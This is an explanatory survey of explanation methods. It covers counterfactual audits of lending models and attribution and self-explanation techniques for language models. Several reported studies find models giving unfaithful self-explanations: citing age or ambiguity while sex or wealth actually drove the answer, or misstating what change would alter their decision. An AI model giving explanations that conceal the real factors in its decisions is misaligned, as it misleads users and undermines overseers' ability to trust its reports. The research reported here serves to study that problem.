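At the middle level, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself, and might look for explanations that seem worse than they should be. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with many different seeds, once with every feature free to change and once with the sensitive features fixed, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people. In 25 of 100 matched pairs of runs, the search that avoided sensitive features found explanations with fewer changes than the unrestricted search did. This version of DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a narrower search can avoid pointless changes by chance.

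The differences between seeds were frequently larger than the effect of cherry-picking, so the cherry-picked explanations often looked as good as honest ones, or better. A provider could attribute almost any odd result to chance.

At the lowest level the auditor has only the explanations, like the refused applicants with their letters. Detection is then practically impossible, because some combination of model, method and ranking rule could have produced almost any set of explanations. It becomes possible if the provider has committed to a simple type of model. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear formula, but in its letters it advises women to earn more and men to earn less. No linear formula could produce both kinds of advice, so the bank's account must be false.

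At every level, showing that a provider broke its own rule is much easier than clearing it, because one better counterfactual proves a violation, while clearing the provider would require ruling out every alternative. Hinns and colleagues studied only one kind of selection, mostly with one search method and one dataset, so the figures would differ elsewhere, but the problem of undisclosed alternatives would remain.

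### Making an audit harder to cheat

Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the provider's choices before it explains anything. A bank would have to declare in advance its search method, distance formula, limits on changes, random seeds and how much computing the search may use. The computing limit would be counted in steps rather than minutes, because a faster machine finds different answers in the same time. If the search involves randomness, a regulator could prescribe the seeds or require results from several of them.

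They would like whole sectors, such as banking, to agree on these choices, since a lender that sets its own standard can choose one that suits it. But a shared standard that kept sex fixed would hide sex discrimination at every bank that followed it, so an audit needs a separate counterfactual search in which protected features can change.

A fixed procedure is of little use unless somebody can repeat it. With the code, settings and seeds, an auditor can confirm that the bank's explanations came from the declared procedure, and can try other seeds to see whether the published results are typical. These tests do not show that the bank disclosed everything it tried, but they make lying riskier because the auditor can check each published explanation.

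An auditor with access to the model can do much more. She can search for counterfactuals herself instead of judging the ones she receives, and she can test a region by running many cases from it through the model. Providers resist disclosure to protect trade secrets, but Yadav and colleagues suggest two ways around this. A trusted third party could hold the model and answer the auditor's questions. Or the provider could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. They leave adapting their audits to such techniques to future work.

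An auditor with access to the model can also test for discrimination directly, without any explanation from the provider. To check Alice's case, the auditor can run the model once with Alice's sex changed and nothing else changed. To look for the same problem across all applicants, the auditor can use the 300 random pairs.

However, comparing pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex will not reveal a proxy. If the bank's model never receives an applicant's sex but penalises applicants from women's colleges, changing the sex on the form has no effect. The auditor has to compare outcomes for real groups of women and men. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, approval rates of 40% and 60% immediately revealed the bias, whichever feature the model had used.

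Such comparisons require deciding what counts as fair. One standard is equal approval rates. Another is equal approval rates among people who would repay, which a lender can meet while approving fewer women overall. Popoola and Sheppard note that several common standards cannot all hold at once when groups repay at different rates. They also describe a model that approves two people who are identical except for their group, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. Comparing the decisions would not show this, but comparing the scores could, so auditors have reason to ask for both.

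All these tests require access to the model the bank actually uses. An auditor can guard against a substitute by first collecting the decisions that real applicants received, then submitting the same applications and checking that the answers match.

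## Explanations of language-model answers

An auditor can easily test the bank's formula because it turns three numbers into one. A language model takes in text, sometimes many pages of it, and usually answers in text. To explain such an answer, someone first has to decide what counts as a feature, what number to explain, and how to tell a small change from a large one.

A *feature* can be a token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit), a phrase, a sentence, or a whole document retrieved by a search tool. Smaller units are more precise, but they take more computation and often mean little on their own. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used GPT-5-mini to predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 17 percentage points when it was shown which sentence had most influenced the first answer. Showing it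 the most important word or short span made almost no difference.

The *number to explain* is usually the probability that the model would produce the answer it gave. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. When a company does not reveal these probabilities, an analyst can ask the same question several times and count how often the answer contains, say, the word "no".

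A *minimal change* is harder to define. One common measure of closeness is

1 − number of edits / length of the longer text

Counting word edits doesn't measure how much the meaning of a text changes. Changing "she repaid the loan" to "she never repaid the loan" takes one edit in five words, which gives a closeness score of 0.8, but it reverses the meaning. Changing it to "the borrower cleared her debt" replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure similarity of meaning in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Neither measure can prove that an edit is the smallest possible, because nobody can try every text.

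### Removing sentences from the context

Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an applicant's file and asks for a summary, which includes the statement "She has a permanent job". The officer wants to know which sentences in the file led to it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that closely resembles LIME:

1. Divide the file into sentences.
2. Make copies of the file, each with a random selection of sentences removed.
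3. For each copy, compute the probability that the model would produce the original statement, given the question and the summary up to that point.
4. Convert each probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present.

The linear model's weights are the sentences' scores. The fit minimises

Σᵢ (gᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

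Here gᵢ is the log-odds for copy i, vᵢⱼ is 1 if that copy contains sentence j and 0 if not, wⱼ is the sentence's weight, and b is a constant. The last term penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero, and λ controls the strength of the penalty.

Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities do, because probabilities cannot go above 1. Suppose the statement has a probability of 98% with the full file, 88% without one key sentence, and 50% without two. The first removal lowers the probability by 10 points and the second by 38, but the log-odds fall in nearly equal steps, from about 4 to 2 to 0.

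The regression penalty reduces the number of model runs needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 altered copies of a 98-sentence text to explain Llama-3-8B's answer about Antarctic weather. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights, one per sentence, from 32 results. The penalised version can work when only a few sentences matter, and here two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

The method removes many sentences at once because the file may repeat information. If the file mentions the permanent job twice, removing either sentence alone changes little, so a method that removes one sentence at a time would give both a score near zero. In copies with random sentences removed, both are sometimes missing, so each gets roughly half the credit. A linear model still can't show that either sentence alone would have been enough.

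A sentence with a high score led the model to make the statement but may not support it. If the model misread "her permanent job ended in March", that sentence could get the highest score. An ordinary citation, by contrast, may support a statement without having influenced the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their scores helped language models check their own statements and helped detect text that someone had planted in the context to control the answer.

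### Letting people choose the units

Sentences are not always the right unit to score. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group the words themselves. The tool then removes groups at random, collects ten answers from the language model for each altered text, and computes SHAP scores from the share of answers that meet a condition the user sets.

In their worked example, GPT-4o mini correctly advised a customer who would not eat raw meat against a restaurant that served only steak tartare. Sentence scores identified the right two sentences, but not the facts within them. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", which received high scores, and the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The tool calculates fidelity by deleting or adding the highest-scoring text first and tracking how quickly the answer changes.

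Boyle and colleagues had ten people make explanations with the tool. The six with machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7, and the four without rated it at 3.0. Both groups said it helped them understand the language model (5.8 and 6.3). Four other people, all specialists, compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods. They found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, against 28% for MExGen, which chooses its own units, and 8% for a version of SHAP.

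These are ratings and preferences from very few people, and nobody had to predict what the model would do. Someone who keeps regrouping words until the result looks sensible may also confirm what they already believed. The fidelity score is a partial safeguard, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat circular, because the importance scores and the fidelity check both rely on removing text.

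### Asking the model to explain itself

Unlike the bank's formula, a language model can generate an explanation of its answer when asked. These self-explanations are easy to get and read, but the model produces them the same way as any other text, so they may be wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation may also affect the decision.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help readers predict the effect of a change, which it called counterfactual simulatability. A reader uses the model's explanation to infer its answer to a changed question, and the researcher then puts that question to the model. The test measures how often these inferences are correct (precision) and how far they extend beyond the original case (generality).

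The changed question has to be chosen carefully. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model generates the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader who predicts the model's answer incorrectly may have understood the explanation but not known what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

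### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A more direct test is to ask the model what change would have altered its answer, then make that change and check whether the answer changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models used two to four features to judge whether a person earned over $50,000, a house cost over $1.5 million, or a patient had heart disease. The researchers wrote out every possible combination of feature values as text and recorded each model's answers, so they knew the smallest change that would alter any answer.

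They asked for counterfactuals in two ways, once with no further conditions and once with an instruction to make the smallest possible change.

| | No conditions | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Income counterfactuals that altered the answer, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Counterfactuals that were the smallest possible, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot by o3 when the answer changed: income, houses, heart disease | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

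The overshoot is how far a change goes beyond the smallest one that works, as a share of the greatest distance between any two cases. Without conditions, o3 always proposed changes that altered its answer, but they were often extreme. When asked to change a house so that its answer became "over $1.5 million", it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. A bank that worked like this would tell the refused applicant that she could get the loan with an enormous income and no debt. With the second instruction, the bank might tell her to earn 32,000 euros, then refuse her again even if she did.

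Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out two simple causes of failed counterfactuals. When they reworded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so unstable answers were not the main problem. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four cases in a separate test. The models seem unable to predict their own answers well enough. Telling one model to predict its answer to each candidate counterfactual raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

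Kalyvas and colleagues tested models on ordinary text instead, using film reviews and pairs of sentences where the model judged whether one followed from the other. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, larger ones changed their own answers more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but they tested fewer small models and used a stricter standard.

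Making an explanation look better can make it less accurate. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important. But the edits changed the models' answers no more reliably, and often less reliably.

Software can make up for these failures by testing each edit. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) feed the test results back to the model so it can revise edits that failed. This produces better counterfactuals, but the reliability comes from running the model again, as in any other counterfactual search, not from the model's knowledge of itself.

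### Naming the factors that mattered

Self-explanations can also leave out a factor that changed the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

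To measure this more generally, they gave each factor in a question two scores. The first, its effect, is how much the model's answers shift when another model, GPT-4o, edits the factor. The second is the share of explanations that cite the factor as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores, so 1 is best and 0 means no relationship.

One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which man was incompetent. The models almost always answered that they could not tell.

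| Factor | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models explained that the question was ambiguous. Yet when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to avoid judging people by social group, and that the explanations concealed this. GPT-3.5's score of 0.72 also seems too high, since its explanations almost never cited wealth, the factor with the second-largest effect.

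Over 30 such questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30, respectively. The samples were too small to rank the models, as the plausible range for GPT-4o on the first set ran from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual omissions are more informative. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other factor, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

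### When another model is the reader

The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as readers. Each saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

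(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the score is the 6-point gain divided by the 20 points possible, or 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped most with diabetes cases (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%).

A perfect score was impossible because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated that even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's usual answer to every question would have scored only 78%. Its explanations scored 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

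Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

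Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The models' own explanations were better by only 2 to 4 percentage points (30–36% against 28–33%). The researchers see this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge accounts for a small part of the benefit, since another model's explanation worked nearly as well.

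*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined unexpected behaviour in real conversations rather than tabular data. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30. They then tested whether models could predict how such edits would affect their own answers.

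Without training, the models could barely do this. In one test, a user added an opinion to a question, and the model had to say whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Qwen3-8B almost always said yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no. After training on about 37,000 tested edits, Qwen3-8B said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B still recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

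Training on a wide range of edits improved both models' predictions on new conversations, to about the level Claude Opus 4.8 reached by reading the same conversations. When models were trained to write full explanations, the results helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific effects confidently and were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models had special knowledge of themselves, since a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

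Other researchers train models directly on their explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an added factor when that factor changed its decision, and for leaving it out otherwise. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well it helps an outside reader predict the model's behavior.

### When people are the readers

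Much less evidence comes from studies with people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. If this pattern holds more widely, self-explanations mostly make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions more accurate.

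The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but that a vivid detail could mislead. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous. The participant had predicted GPT-4's answer correctly before reading the explanation, but predicted it incorrectly afterward.

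Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models. The weaker reader's accuracy rose by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may be artificial. Without explanations, the weaker reader scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that it often declined to guess and that the scoring counted this as wrong.

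When a language model and human participants answered the same questions, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured with language models as readers may therefore not hold for people. None of these studies tested human readers on explanations from a model newer than GPT-4.
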